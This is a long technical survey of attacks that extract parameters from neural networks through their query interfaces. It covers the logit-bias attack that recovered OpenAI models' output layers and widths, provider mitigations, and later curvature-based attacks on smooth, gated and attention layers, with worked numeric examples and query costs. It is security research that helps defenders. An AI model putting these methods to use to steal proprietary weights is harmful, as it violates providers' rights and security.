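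At the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias option let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Customers used it, for example, to block unwanted words or restrict answers to a fixed list.

Together, the two features let an attacker recover every logit. The attacker uses the bias to push otherwise unlikely tokens into the top five, where their log-probabilities are visible. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token in the same answer cancels the softmax's normalising term, and the attacker then subtracts the known bias. The reference token takes one of the five places, so each query gives four new logits.

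A full logit vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the width, d, takes fewer queries per prompt, because the attacker needs the logits of any set of slightly more than d tokens. For a width of 2,048, the attacker needs a little over 2,048 logits for each of a little over 2,048 prompts, which takes just over a million queries.

An attacker who can set the bias but can't see any log-probabilities has to search for the point at which one token overtakes another, much as hard-label attacks on ReLU networks search for the decision boundary. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. Hiding the log-probabilities therefore meant the attack needed about fifteen times as many queries, but didn't stop it. The search is easier than in the ReLU case because the bias lets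 the attacker change the logits directly.

### What it cost and what it found

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that all five recovered widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
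| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 (chat) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues extracted the full matrix only for Ada and Babbage, at a combined cost of under $20 and with an error of at most 7 × 10⁻⁴ per weight. They skipped this step for the other three models to keep the weights secure. The figure of under $2,000 in their abstract is for the instruct version of GPT-3.5-turbo, and their estimate for the chat version is four times as high. They also left the widths of both GPT-3.5-turbo models out of the paper at OpenAI's request.

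Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a number for GPT-3.5-turbo. The service could return slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware, so they used the gap between the two most likely tokens to work out which answers belonged together. The singular values of nearly 6,000 reconstructed outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

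Their published estimate is nevertheless 4,096. They reasoned that widths are traditionally powers of two and that corrupted outputs would make the reading too high. About 500 such outputs would account for the difference. These errors can only add dimensions, so the reading is good evidence that the width was not much above 4,650. The evidence for 4,096 is weaker because developers don't always choose powers of two. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 or 6,656. The estimate of about 7 billion active parameters also assumes a width of 4,096, along with the usual proportions of models that wide.

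Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the subspace itself. A customer who knows it needs only about d of an output's logits to calculate the rest. In the toy model, token 3's logit is always the sum of the first two, so if those are 4 and 1, the third must be 5. The logits of tokens 4 and 5 can be calculated in the same way. For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, they estimated that this would reduce the number of calls needed for a full output from 25,000 to about 800.

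The subspace also identifies the model. An output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in any other checkpoint's, even the ones just before and after it. A customer could use this to audit a provider. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model, whereas a new subspace suggests a full retraining.

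### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues had found the method in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both made it harder to combine log-probabilities with logit bias. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer noticed that the bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. OpenAI still documented the bias option with its old range of −100 to 100.

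This made the attack require more queries but did not prevent it. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the protection now depended on the number of queries, and that anyone who had already found a model's subspace could publish it, which would let everyone obtain later outputs with fewer queries. Removing logit bias would have been more effective, but would have hurt customers with legitimate uses for it. Providers that had never offered it, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still returning log-probabilities, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025).

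Changes to the model itself looked less promising. Carlini and colleagues found that storing LLaMA-7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to the attack. Adding noise to the logits hinders the attack but also makes the answers less useful. A provider can, however, disguise the width by adding columns to U and feeding them small random numbers. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

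The two groups disagreed about whether providers needed to change their interfaces. Finlayson and colleagues saw no need, and thought that being able to audit a provider mattered more than the secrecy the provider lost. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability, though they too saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer. Neither group used the recovered matrix to build a competing model or to attack the target in another way, so there was little evidence that the leak was dangerous. The stronger reason for concern was that someone might find a way to extract the next layer too.

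### Why it worked on a transformer, and why it stops there

Carlini and colleagues listed five obstacles to using the ReLU attacks on production models, and their own attack avoids all of them. The attacker can send only tokens, but random prompts are enough because the attack never has to move an input by a tiny amount. Attention, normalisation and smooth activations are all part of the unknown function that produces g, and the attack doesn't depend on how that function works as long as its outputs span all d dimensions. A larger model requires more queries only if it is wider or has a larger vocabulary, so adding layers doesn't change the number. Limited precision makes the singular values less exact, but the drop in them is still visible.

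The attack reveals very little about the layers below the last one because it ignores them. Once the attacker has UG, they can turn the logits for any prompt into G⁻¹g, the final hidden vector in unknown coordinates. In the layer-by-layer ReLU attacks, the attacker knows the input to the next layer and can control it. Here the attacker has only an output, and the input to the layer that produced it depends on the rest of the network, which is still unknown.

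The low-rank argument doesn't extend to the last FFN either, because it requires a linear map from a few numbers to many. W₂, the map closest to the output, goes from many numbers to fewer, so its outputs can fill all d dimensions and show no drop in the singular values. The attacker also sees only the normalised sum of these outputs and those of every earlier layer. W₁ goes from few numbers to many, but a nonlinear activation immediately follows it.

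Suppose the toy model applied an activation, ReLU, to its five logits before returning them. The answers to the first two prompts would stay the same, but the third would become (2, 0, 1, 5, 0), which is no longer a combination of the other two. With two more prompts, whose hidden vectors are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the answers would span all five dimensions, and the attacker could no longer see that the model has width two. Carlini and colleagues suggest using this as a defence, by splitting the output projection into two layers with a non-linear function between them, though the extra layer would need a lot of computation.

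Carlini and colleagues are sceptical that the attack will go further. In the paper, they see "no obvious methodology" for reaching a second layer, because of the non-linear functions in between. In the accompanying post, they say the attack could "probably not" be extended to the whole model, at least not directly. The extension they describe in most detail stays within the last layer. If a provider stores U in 4 or 8 bits, almost every choice of G gives a matrix whose entries don't fit that format, so in principle an attacker could find the right G by searching for one that gives a matrix whose entries do. The general form of this search problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works, but particular cases may be easier.

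## Smooth activations without kinks, up to August 2026

The ReLU attacks start from a jump in the slope. The slope of GELU(z) = z·Φ(z) is

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z·φ(z)

where φ is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution. It is 0.13 at z = −0.5, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.87 at z = 0.5, and it takes every value in between. A GELU neuron therefore has no kink. An attacker who keeps halving an interval finds slightly different slopes at its two ends, however short it gets.

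The loss of exact linearity does even more damage. Take the two-neuron example from the ReLU attacks and put GELU in place of ReLU:

f(x) = 2·GELU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − GELU(3x₁ − x₂)

With ReLU, neuron A, whose input is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, had a kink at (1, 0), and the network's slopes at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) differed by exactly (2, 4). With GELU, the slope goes from (−3.12, 1.66) to (−1.27, 4.47), a difference of (1.85, 2.81). Neuron A has only partly switched on between the two points, and neuron B no longer cancels exactly because its slope has changed a little. An attacker comparing the two slopes would conclude that A's weights are in the ratio 1 to 1.52, when the true ratio is 1 to 2. Moving the points closer together doesn't help, because A then switches even less.

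### Activations that straighten out

GELU bends noticeably only near zero. It differs from ReLU by 0.004 at z = ±3 and by 6 × 10⁻⁹ at z = ±6. SiLU straightens more slowly and still differs from ReLU by 0.015 at z = ±6. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses this near-linearity away from zero to recover both weights and biases. It covers networks whose activations become linear outside a narrow zone, including GELU, SiLU, SELU and the sigmoid. The attack compares adjacent zones in which the network is almost linear, and uses higher derivatives where the ReLU attacks used kinks.

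The example network shows why comparing zones can work. At (3, −1), A's input is 0 and B's is 10. A step of (1.2, 2.4) raises them to 6 and 11.2, and the opposite step lowers them to −6 and 8.8. The network's slopes at these two points differ by (2, 4) to within one part in ten million, because A switches almost completely between them while B's slope stays practically 1.

For this to work, all the other neurons must also be outside their bent zones, which becomes unlikely in a wide layer. In the first layer, an attacker who can send any real vector can get around this by scaling up the input. Multiplying the input vector by a hundred makes each neuron's input roughly a hundred times larger, while the bent zone stays the same width. LayerNorm or RMSNorm in front of the layer would undo this scaling.

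Inside a bent zone, the attacker can use the second derivative. For GELU it is

GELU″(z) = (2 − z²)·φ(z)

This second derivative is 0.80 at z = 0, crosses zero at z = ±√2, dips slightly below zero and then returns towards it. Along a line through the input space, each neuron leaves a bump in the second derivative, centred where a ReLU neuron would have its kink. Larger weights make the bump narrower, so its width shows how large they are, whereas a kink has no width to measure. When x₁ increases by 1, A's input increases by 1 and B's by 3, so the zero crossings of A's bump are 2.83 apart and those of B's are 0.94 apart.

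The shape of the bump depends on the activation. GELU's second derivative dips to −14% of its peak value and SiLU's to −7%, and no choice of weights changes these ratios. Keeping the activation secret therefore does little to protect the model, and Asselineau and colleagues show that an attacker can identify it. They also found that, for several activations, a neuron's weights are easier to recover up to scale than with ReLU.

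The sign problem remains with GELU and SiLU, because both satisfy σ(z) = z + σ(−z), as ReLU does. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) puts the two in one class because of this identity, which makes each the sum of z/2 and an even function, one that takes the same value at z and −z. If the attacker gets A's sign wrong, f changes by 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, just as it did with ReLU. This difference is linear, so its second derivative is zero and curvature alone can't reveal the error.

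Such identities also limit what any attack can recover. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) develops a general theory of how they let different networks compute the same function. Its simplest example is a pair of neurons, tanh(z) + tanh(−z), whose outputs always cancel, so no query can reveal the pair. With GELU, the pair GELU(z) − GELU(−z) equals the linear function z. Three such pairs whose linear functions sum to zero would also cancel, and no query could reveal them.

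The attack by Asselineau and colleagues (CRYPTO 2026) needs high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues instead exploit the arithmetic in systems that run a network on private data. These systems often compute with whole numbers in a fixed range, where a value that grows too large wraps round to the opposite end. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 127 + 1 becomes −128. This wraparound creates a jump in the output even when the activation is smooth. Zhang and colleagues used these jumps to recover every parameter of networks with smooth, unbounded activations, at much lower precision than earlier work needed. Because the method depends on wraparound, it doesn't carry over to a model that runs in ordinary floating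 point.

Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, use raw outputs or hard labels to attack five further activations that are closer to ReLU. Each of the five has at least one point where its value or one of its derivatives jumps. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small fixed number instead of setting them to zero, and PReLU learns that number during training. HardTanh cuts values off at −1 and 1. ELU usually equals eᶻ − 1 for negative z and z for positive z, so its slope is continuous at zero but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0. The step function jumps in value and is flat everywhere else. GELU and SiLU have no such points. Qi and colleagues also discuss whether mixing several activations in one network could make it harder to extract.

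### Reading weights from curvature

In a wide layer, many neurons can be in their bent zones at once, so their bumps can overlap. A different kind of attack measures the combined curvature of all the neurons, then separates the individual neurons' contributions.

It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry in row p and column q measures how the slope along coordinate p changes as coordinate q moves. Any one output of an ordinary FFN, or any fixed combination of its outputs, has the form

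s(x) = Σ_j α_j σ(w_j·x + c_j) + constant

where w_j and c_j are neuron j's incoming weights and bias, and α_j is its outgoing weight to that output. Differentiating once brings out a factor w_j, and differentiating again brings out another:

H(x) = Σ_j α_j σ″(w_j·x + c_j) w_j w_jᵀ

The matrix w_j w_jᵀ contains all pairwise products of neuron j's weights. It has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of w_j. Only the coefficients of these matrices change with the output and the input. Residual addition doesn't affect the matrices either, because adding x to the output changes its slope but not its curvature.

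Now give the example network a second output, GELU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + GELU(3x₁ − x₂), and measure both Hessians at (1/7, 3/7), where both neurons have input 0. Apart from a common factor of 0.80, they are

H₁ = [−7, 7; 7, 7]

H₂ = [10, −1; −1, 5]

with a semicolon between rows. H₁ alone doesn't determine the weights. It is 2 times the matrix for (1, 2) minus the matrix for (3, −1), but it is also 7 times the matrix for (1, 1) minus 14 times the matrix for (1, 0). The false pair of directions can't produce H₂, however, so two Hessians rule it out.

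To find the true pair, the attacker looks for combinations H₁ + λH₂ of rank one. A two-by-two matrix has rank below two when its determinant is zero. The determinant of H₁ + λH₂ is 49(λ − 1)(λ + 2), which is zero at λ = 1 and λ = −2. For λ = 1 the combination is [3, 6; 6, 12], whose rows are multiples of (1, 2). For λ = −2 it is [−27, 9; 9, −3], whose rows are multiples of (3, −1). These two vectors are the weights of A and B up to scale and sign.

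Mathematicians knew that second derivatives reveal a network's weights before anyone used them to attack transformers. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, credit work by Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies that recovered shallow networks from approximate first and second derivatives. Later papers by Fornasier and others extended the approach to deeper networks, and to shallow networks with more neurons than inputs but fewer than the square of the number of inputs. A transformer's FFN is normally in this last class. The determinant calculation doesn't work when there are more neurons than inputs, so the attacker has to search for the directions numerically.

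### One FFN in a small vision transformer

In August 2026, Hasan and Vassilev tried this on six small vision transformers they had trained on CIFAR-10, three with GELU and three with SiLU. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each one as a token. Each model had four blocks, a width of 64, and 128 hidden neurons per FFN. The models classified about 78% to 80% of the test pictures correctly.

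The oracle is one FFN, usually the one in the last block. The attacker can send it any vector of 64 real numbers and see all 64 numbers it returns. The queries enter after LayerNorm, whose curvature would otherwise mix with the FFN's. The attacker also knows the FFN's dimensions and activation function.

Value queries give the Hessian through small steps around one base point. For an off-diagonal entry, the attacker moves two coordinates by a small amount h in all four combinations of up and down. They add the outputs for the two moves in which both coordinates go the same way, subtract the other two and divide by 4h². A diagonal entry takes one step up and one step down, together with the value at the base point. With d inputs the total is

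1 + 2d + 4·d(d − 1)/2 = 2d² + 1

or 8,193 queries for d = 64. Each answer contains all 64 outputs, so the same queries give 64 Hessians, which the attacker can mix in any proportions without asking anything more. Hasan and Vassilev formed 16 random mixtures. They then used numerical optimisation to look for 128 directions that, with suitable coefficients, reproduce all 16 matrices. From three random starts they kept the one that reproduced the matrices best.

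They paired each recovered direction with a true one and scored the match by the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.9187 for the GELU models and 0.9402 for the SiLU models. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, so these directions are approximate, unlike the nearly exact weights from the ReLU attack of 2020. In the other three blocks of one GELU model, the average was between 0.89 and 0.94.

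The number of Hessians makes a large difference, as the results for one model of each kind show.

| Hessians | GELU: average cosine | GELU: directions above 0.90 | SiLU: average cosine | SiLU: directions above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0% | 0.52 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 66% | 0.75 | 36% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 87% | 0.94 | 92% |
| 32 | 0.93 | 88% | 0.96 | 95% |

Four matrices are too few because they provide fewer numbers than there are unknowns. A symmetric 64 × 64 matrix has 2,080 independent entries, so four provide 8,320, while the 128 directions and their coefficients have 8,576 degrees of freedom. The optimisation could still reproduce the four matrices with low error using the wrong directions. An attacker has no true weights to compare with, so they can't take a good fit as proof of recovery.

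With eight Hessians the counts no longer rule out recovery, and Hasan and Vassilev checked numerically that in all six models no small change to the directions and coefficients leaves the Hessians unchanged. A quite different set of directions could still fit equally well. Hasan and Vassilev attribute the better results with 16 Hessians to a better-conditioned problem, in which measurement errors cause smaller errors in the directions. That can't be the whole explanation, since with 16 Hessians the SiLU problem was the worse conditioned of the two, yet its directions were more accurate.

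More exact measurements would hardly have helped. When Hasan and Vassilev gave the optimiser exact Hessians computed from the true weights of one GELU model, the average cosine rose only from 0.920 to 0.934. Most of the remaining error must come from separating the matrices into neurons, or from neurons that contribute little to the Hessians at the chosen point. A neuron has almost no curvature there if its input is close to √2 or −√2, or far from zero. More base points would reveal such neurons, at 8,193 queries each, but the main experiment used only one.

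The directions do not determine the length or sign of each neuron's weights, the biases, or any of W₂. Hasan and Vassilev held the directions fixed and fitted everything else to 12,000 further outputs from the same FFN, this time for inputs that occur when the model processes real pictures. They then replaced the original FFN with the copy and left the rest of the transformer unchanged. With GELU, the altered classifier chose the same class as the original for 92.8% of test pictures, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. With SiLU, the figures were 95.0% and 0.6 percentage points.

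These percentages describe a classifier that keeps three of the original's four FFNs, all its attention layers and its output layer. The main results include no comparison with a copy fitted to the same 12,000 answers without the recovered directions, so they don't show how much the directions contributed. The copy's individual neurons resemble the original's much less closely than its overall behaviour does. The outputs of matched hidden neurons in the two had an average correlation of 0.71 for GELU and 0.81 for SiLU.

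The number of queries grows with the square of the width and doesn't depend directly on the number of neurons. For a width of 4,096, as in the smallest LLaMA model, a single base point would take 33.6 million queries.

### When to look for curvature and when for jumps

A ReLU network's Hessian is zero at almost every input, so it gives a curvature attack no useful information. Steps that cross a kink give a nonzero estimate, but its size depends on where the kink falls between the query points.

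The activation GELU(kz)/k is GELU at k = 1 and approaches ReLU as k grows. Its bent zone is k times narrower than GELU's, and its curvature at the centre is k times larger. At k = 100, a random base point would miss the bent zones of most neurons, but comparing slopes on either side of a zone would work almost as well as for ReLU. Larger weights have the same effect as a larger k, so the better method depends on the size of the neurons' inputs as well as on the activation. The shared curvature is useful to an attacker when many neurons are in their bent zones at once, but comparing neighbouring near-linear zones is better when almost none are.

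### Gated networks

The FFNs in Llama-style models have two branches, and Hasan and Vassilev left these for future work. In such a network a hidden unit computes σ(a·x)(b·x), where a is a row of the gate matrix W_g and b is the matching row of W_u. The slope of this product is

σ′(a·x)(b·x) a + σ(a·x) b

and differentiating again gives the Hessian

σ″(a·x)(b·x) aaᵀ + σ′(a·x)(abᵀ + baᵀ)

The first term has the same form as in an ordinary FFN. The second mixes the two branches, and there is no bbᵀ term because b·x is linear. An attack designed only for matrices of the form wwᵀ would therefore fit the mixed term with neurons that don't exist.

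In the same month, Shi and Fu (2026) presented an attack on FFNs with gated linear units (GLUs) in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. They recover the gate directions a from Hessians and nearly everything else by comparing the outputs at x and −x. Their method applies only to networks without biases, such as the models they tested.

An attacker can identify the gate direction a because the bbᵀ term is missing. Any mixture of a single unit's two matrices has the form p·aaᵀ + q·(abᵀ + baᵀ). In coordinates along a and b this is [p, q; q, 0], with determinant −q², so it has rank one only when q is zero, which leaves only a multiple of aaᵀ. The attacker can collect many Hessians, compute their span, and search it for rank-one matrices. With thousands of units, mixtures across different units might also produce rank-one matrices that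 correspond to no gate. Shi and Fu don't prove that this never happens, and rely on tests against the true weights.

The comparison of x with −x rests on the identity behind the sign problem. SiLU(z) is z/2 plus an even function, and Shi and Fu took this observation from Asselineau and colleagues, who had used it to analyse sign ambiguity in ungated networks. Take a unit with one input, a = 2 and b = 3:

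f(x) = SiLU(2x)·3x

Its answers at 1 and −1 are 5.28 and 0.72. Half their sum is 3, which equals ab/2, and half their difference is 2.28. With a = −2, the answers are −0.72 and −5.28, so half the sum is −3 and half the difference is still 2.28. Changing the sign of a therefore changes the sign of the sum but leaves the difference the same.

Shi and Fu first fit the differences, which requires no knowledge of the signs. Each unit's contribution to the difference is proportional to the squared length of a for very small inputs and to the length for very large ones. Measuring at both scales separates this length from the weights of the other branch. In the sums, each unit then contributes a known quantity multiplied by an unknown +1 or −1. They solve the resulting linear equations and round each answer to the nearer sign, whereas the ReLU attacks needed guesses or votes. Only the relative scaling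 of b and the matching column of W₂ remains undetermined.

Gemma, Google's family of open models, uses a tanh approximation of GELU. This approximation also satisfies σ(z) = z + σ(−z), so the sums have the same form, and only the formula for the differences changes.

The main test was on Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 1,024 inputs and 3,072 hidden units in each FFN. Measuring full Hessians over all inputs at 64 base points would have taken 268 million queries. Shi and Fu therefore began with 192 coordinates and set the others to zero, which reduced the number to 9.4 million. Each query returned 128 outputs, so the 64 base points gave 8,192 Hessians, a large enough number to span a space of at most 6,144 dimensions. They then added the remaining coordinates in steps, measuring the Hessian's effect on chosen directions instead of the whole matrix. The complete procedure took 28.5 million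 queries for three of the layers.

| Target, in 64-bit arithmetic | Hidden units | Inputs covered | Outputs covered | Median relative output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 3,072 | all 1,024 | 128 of 1,024 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 8,192 | 256 of 2,048 | 128 of 2,048 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 6,912 | all 1,152 | all 1,152 | 5 × 10⁻³ |

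This amounts to about 6.7 million weights for each Qwen layer. Depending on the layer and the matrix, 84% to 97% of the recovered weights equalled the stored value or one of its nearest neighbours in the model's 16-bit number format. In the Llama test, each of the 8,192 gate directions matched a true one with a cosine of at least 0.9999.

This is far more accurate than the result for the CIFAR-10 transformers, even though gated networks have a more complicated Hessian. A likely reason is the amount of data. Hasan and Vassilev separated 128 neurons using 16 Hessians from one base point, while Shi and Fu had more Hessians than unknown matrices and could look for one direction at a time. The models and methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether more queries alone would make the CIFAR-10 directions as precise.

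On three of the six Qwen layers, the search at first returned fewer directions than there were units. Shi and Fu found the missing ones by searching the same data again for curvature that the known units didn't explain. One of these layers also needed a separate repair when they extended the recovery to all inputs. They attacked each target only once and measured the output error on random Gaussian inputs, so the results don't show how often the attack succeeds or how large the error is on vectors from real text. The errors were larger when the target itself computed at lower precision.

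Shi and Fu assume, as Hasan and Vassilev do, that the attacker can send any real vector directly into the FFN and read its raw output. They give no way to work out the FFN's outputs from a complete model's final output.

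## One attention head, January 2026

The attacks on smooth FFNs treat a layer as a sum of units, each of which applies a known curve to linear functions of the input. An attention head has a different form. For two tokens, x followed by q, a head with score matrix W and value vector v returns

f(x, q) = (exp(xᵀWq)·xᵀv + exp(qᵀWq)·qᵀv) / (exp(xᵀWq) + exp(qᵀWq))

An attention head multiplies tokens together inside exponentials, multiplies those exponentials by the tokens again, and outputs a ratio. In general, this function isn't linear in any region, however small, so an attacker can't cancel the unwanted terms by subtracting slopes.

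A single head is nevertheless easier to extract than a ReLU layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues posted the first version of this result on 23 January 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML published it later that year. Their method relies on the attacker's freedom to choose how many tokens to send, and therefore how many exponentials appear in the ratio. A plain ReLU network doesn't offer this freedom.

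The tokens can be any real vectors of width d, and the model returns one exact number, computed at the last token. It has no position encoding, so a token's score doesn't depend on its position in the sequence.

### One token, then two

If the attacker sends a single token x, the softmax has only one score and gives that token a weight of 1. The answer is then xᵀv, whatever W is. The attacker can therefore get the d entries of v by sending the unit vectors e₁ to e_d one at a time, each with a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere.

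To find column j of W, written w_j, the attacker makes e_j the last token and puts u + e_j in front of it, where u is a probe of their choice. The two scores differ by

(u + e_j)ᵀWe_j − e_jᵀWe_j = uᵀw_j

The unknown score of the last token has dropped out. With two tokens, the softmax also reduces to the sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so the first token's weight is p = sigmoid(uᵀw_j) and the answer is

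y = v_j + p·uᵀv

The attacker already knows v, so they can solve for p and then undo the sigmoid:

p = (y − v_j) / uᵀv

uᵀw_j = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each answer thus becomes one linear equation in the d unknown entries of w_j.

When d = 2, v = (1, 2) and the columns of W are (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.4, 1), six queries are enough to recover all the parameters.

| Tokens sent, last one on the right | Answer | Weight of the first token | Result |
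|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | v₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | v₂ = 2 |
| (2, 0), (1, 0) | 1.6225 | 0.6225 | W₁₁ = 0.5 |
| (1, 1), (1, 0) | 2.1489 | 0.5744 | W₂₁ = 0.3 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | 2.4013 | 0.4013 | W₁₂ = −0.4 |
| (0, 2), (0, 1) | 3.4621 | 0.7311 | W₂₂ = 1 |

In the fourth row, for example, the probe is u = (0, 1), for which uᵀv is 2. The answer exceeds v₁ by 1.1489, so the weight is 1.1489/2, or 0.5744, and ln(0.5744/0.4256) is 0.3.

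In the general proof, the attacker uses d linearly independent probes for each column, which gives d equations with exactly one solution. Recovering all d columns takes d² queries, and the d queries for v bring the total to d² + d. The head has the same number of unknown parameters, so the attack uses one query per parameter. For a width of 4,096, that is 16.8 million queries.

A probe fails only if uᵀv = 0, because the two tokens then have the same value and the output doesn't depend on their attention weights. If v were (1, 0), the probe (0, 1) would return 1 for every possible W. The attacker could instead use (1, 1), which gives the sum 0.5 + 0.3, and subtract the entry they already know. Random Gaussian probes avoid the problem with probability one unless v = 0, in which case no probe can recover W.

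### Why a ReLU layer is harder

Bhattamishra and colleagues find the result somewhat surprising, because a head resembles a ReLU network with one hidden layer in having one matrix, one vector and one nonlinearity. Yet for ReLU networks under minimal assumptions, efficient methods with proofs generally only approximate the function on a given input distribution, such as a Gaussian. Exact recovery typically needs further assumptions about the weights.

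A ReLU network adds up all its neurons on every query, so the attacker has to search for inputs at which only one of them switches. Once the attacker knows v, the output of an attention head that receives two tokens has only one unknown, the score difference. The sigmoid gives a different value for every score difference, whereas ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero. The attacker therefore doesn't need to search, and with random probes can write down all d + d² queries in advance.

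The theorem also covers every head with a nonzero v, including heads designed to resist extraction. No part of such a head's behaviour can be hidden, because its outputs on sequences of one and two tokens determine all its parameters. ReLU networks have no such guarantee, because they can contain narrow bumps that hide part of their behaviour.

In 2020 the ReLU attack needed about 24 queries per weight for its network with 32 hidden neurons, compared with one per parameter for the attention head. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the ReLU attack ran on a trained network in 64-bit arithmetic, while the count for attention comes from a theorem about exact real numbers. Bhattamishra and colleagues report no experiments.

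All this depends on choosing the queries. Learning a head from random examples is a non-convex optimisation problem for the usual loss functions, so it can have misleading local solutions. Guarantees for this approach need substantial assumptions about the data or the training process.

### Heads of low rank

In a real transformer, W is the product of two thin matrices. A model of width 4,096 might have heads of dimension 128, and W then has 16.8 million entries but a rank of at most 128. A d × d matrix of rank r has only r(2d − r) free parameters, or about 1.03 million at these sizes. In the two-dimensional example, if W had rank one, its columns would be multiples of each other. An attacker who knew that one column was (0.5, 0.3) and that the other began with 1 could calculate the remaining entry, 0.6, without querying for it.

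To benefit from this, the attacker replaces the unit vector e_j with an arbitrary last token b and puts a + b in front of it. The same calculation then gives aᵀWb. Bhattamishra and colleagues draw a and b at random and apply a 2015 theorem by Cai and Zhang. It implies that, with high probability, some constant multiple of rd such numbers will determine any matrix of rank r or less.

Many matrices of higher rank match the same numbers, so the attacker picks out the right one by choosing the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values. Minimising this sum favours low-rank matrices because they have few nonzero singular values, and it is a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. The attacker needs only an upper bound on the rank, which is known from the architecture.

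The whole attack takes O(rd) queries, but it is unclear how many queries this saves in practice. The theorem requires C·2rd random measurements, for a constant C that Bhattamishra and colleagues don't specify. In the example 2rd is 1.05 million, so if C were 16 or more, measuring all 16.8 million entries directly would take no more measurements than the attack.

### Saturation

Undoing the sigmoid works well only when neither token dominates. As the score difference grows, the smaller of the two weights shrinks exponentially, so the attacker has to recover the difference from an ever smaller number.

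| Score difference | Smaller weight | Factor by which a tiny error in the weight grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 490 million |

At a difference of 20, an error of up to one billionth in the weight can put the estimate anywhere between 19.6 and 20.7. If the target computes its weights in 32-bit arithmetic, the larger weight rounds to exactly 1 and the difference can't be recovered. The head then returns the value of the dominant token, which depends on v but not on W.

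The remedy is to send shorter probe vectors. The score difference uᵀw_j is proportional to u, so a probe one fortieth as long turns a difference of 20 into 0.5. Bhattamishra and colleagues build their noisy version of the attack on this idea. In that version, the oracle may return any number within τ of the true answer. It gives the same reply whenever the attacker repeats a query, so averaging repeated replies doesn't reduce the error.

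They assume that the attacker knows a bound B ≥ 2 on the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. To find entry W_ij, the attacker sends the token (1/B)e_i + ½e_j followed by ½e_j. The score difference is W_ij/(2B), which lies between −½ and ½, so both attention weights stay between 0.378 and 0.622. In that range, undoing the sigmoid multiplies errors by less than five.

Shorter probes have a cost, however. The attacker must multiply the recovered difference by 2B to get W_ij, which multiplies its error too. The probe's effect on the answer is also B times weaker, so the same amount of noise matters B times as much. Recovering an entry also involves dividing by an entry of v, so the proof requires every nonzero entry of v to be at least some μ > 0 in absolute value, and v to have length at most 1. Under these conditions d + d² queries still suffice to recover W with a total error of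 at most ε, provided that the noise is no larger than about

τ = με / (80B²d)

If v has zero entries, the permitted noise is half as large.

In their summary for a general audience, Bhattamishra and colleagues call the algorithm stable and useful when answers are slightly noisy. But the formula allows very little noise in a large model. With d = 4,096, B = 100, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the answers must be accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹³. 64-bit numbers have that resolution, but 32-bit numbers don't. This accuracy is sufficient for the proof, but an actual attack may need less.

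### Yes-or-no answers

An attacker who learns only whether f(X) is positive can't recover a weight from a single answer. The attacker can't recover the length of v from any number of answers, because doubling v changes none of them. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the attacker can still approximate the direction of v and all of W, using a binary search like those used in hard-label attacks on ReLU networks.

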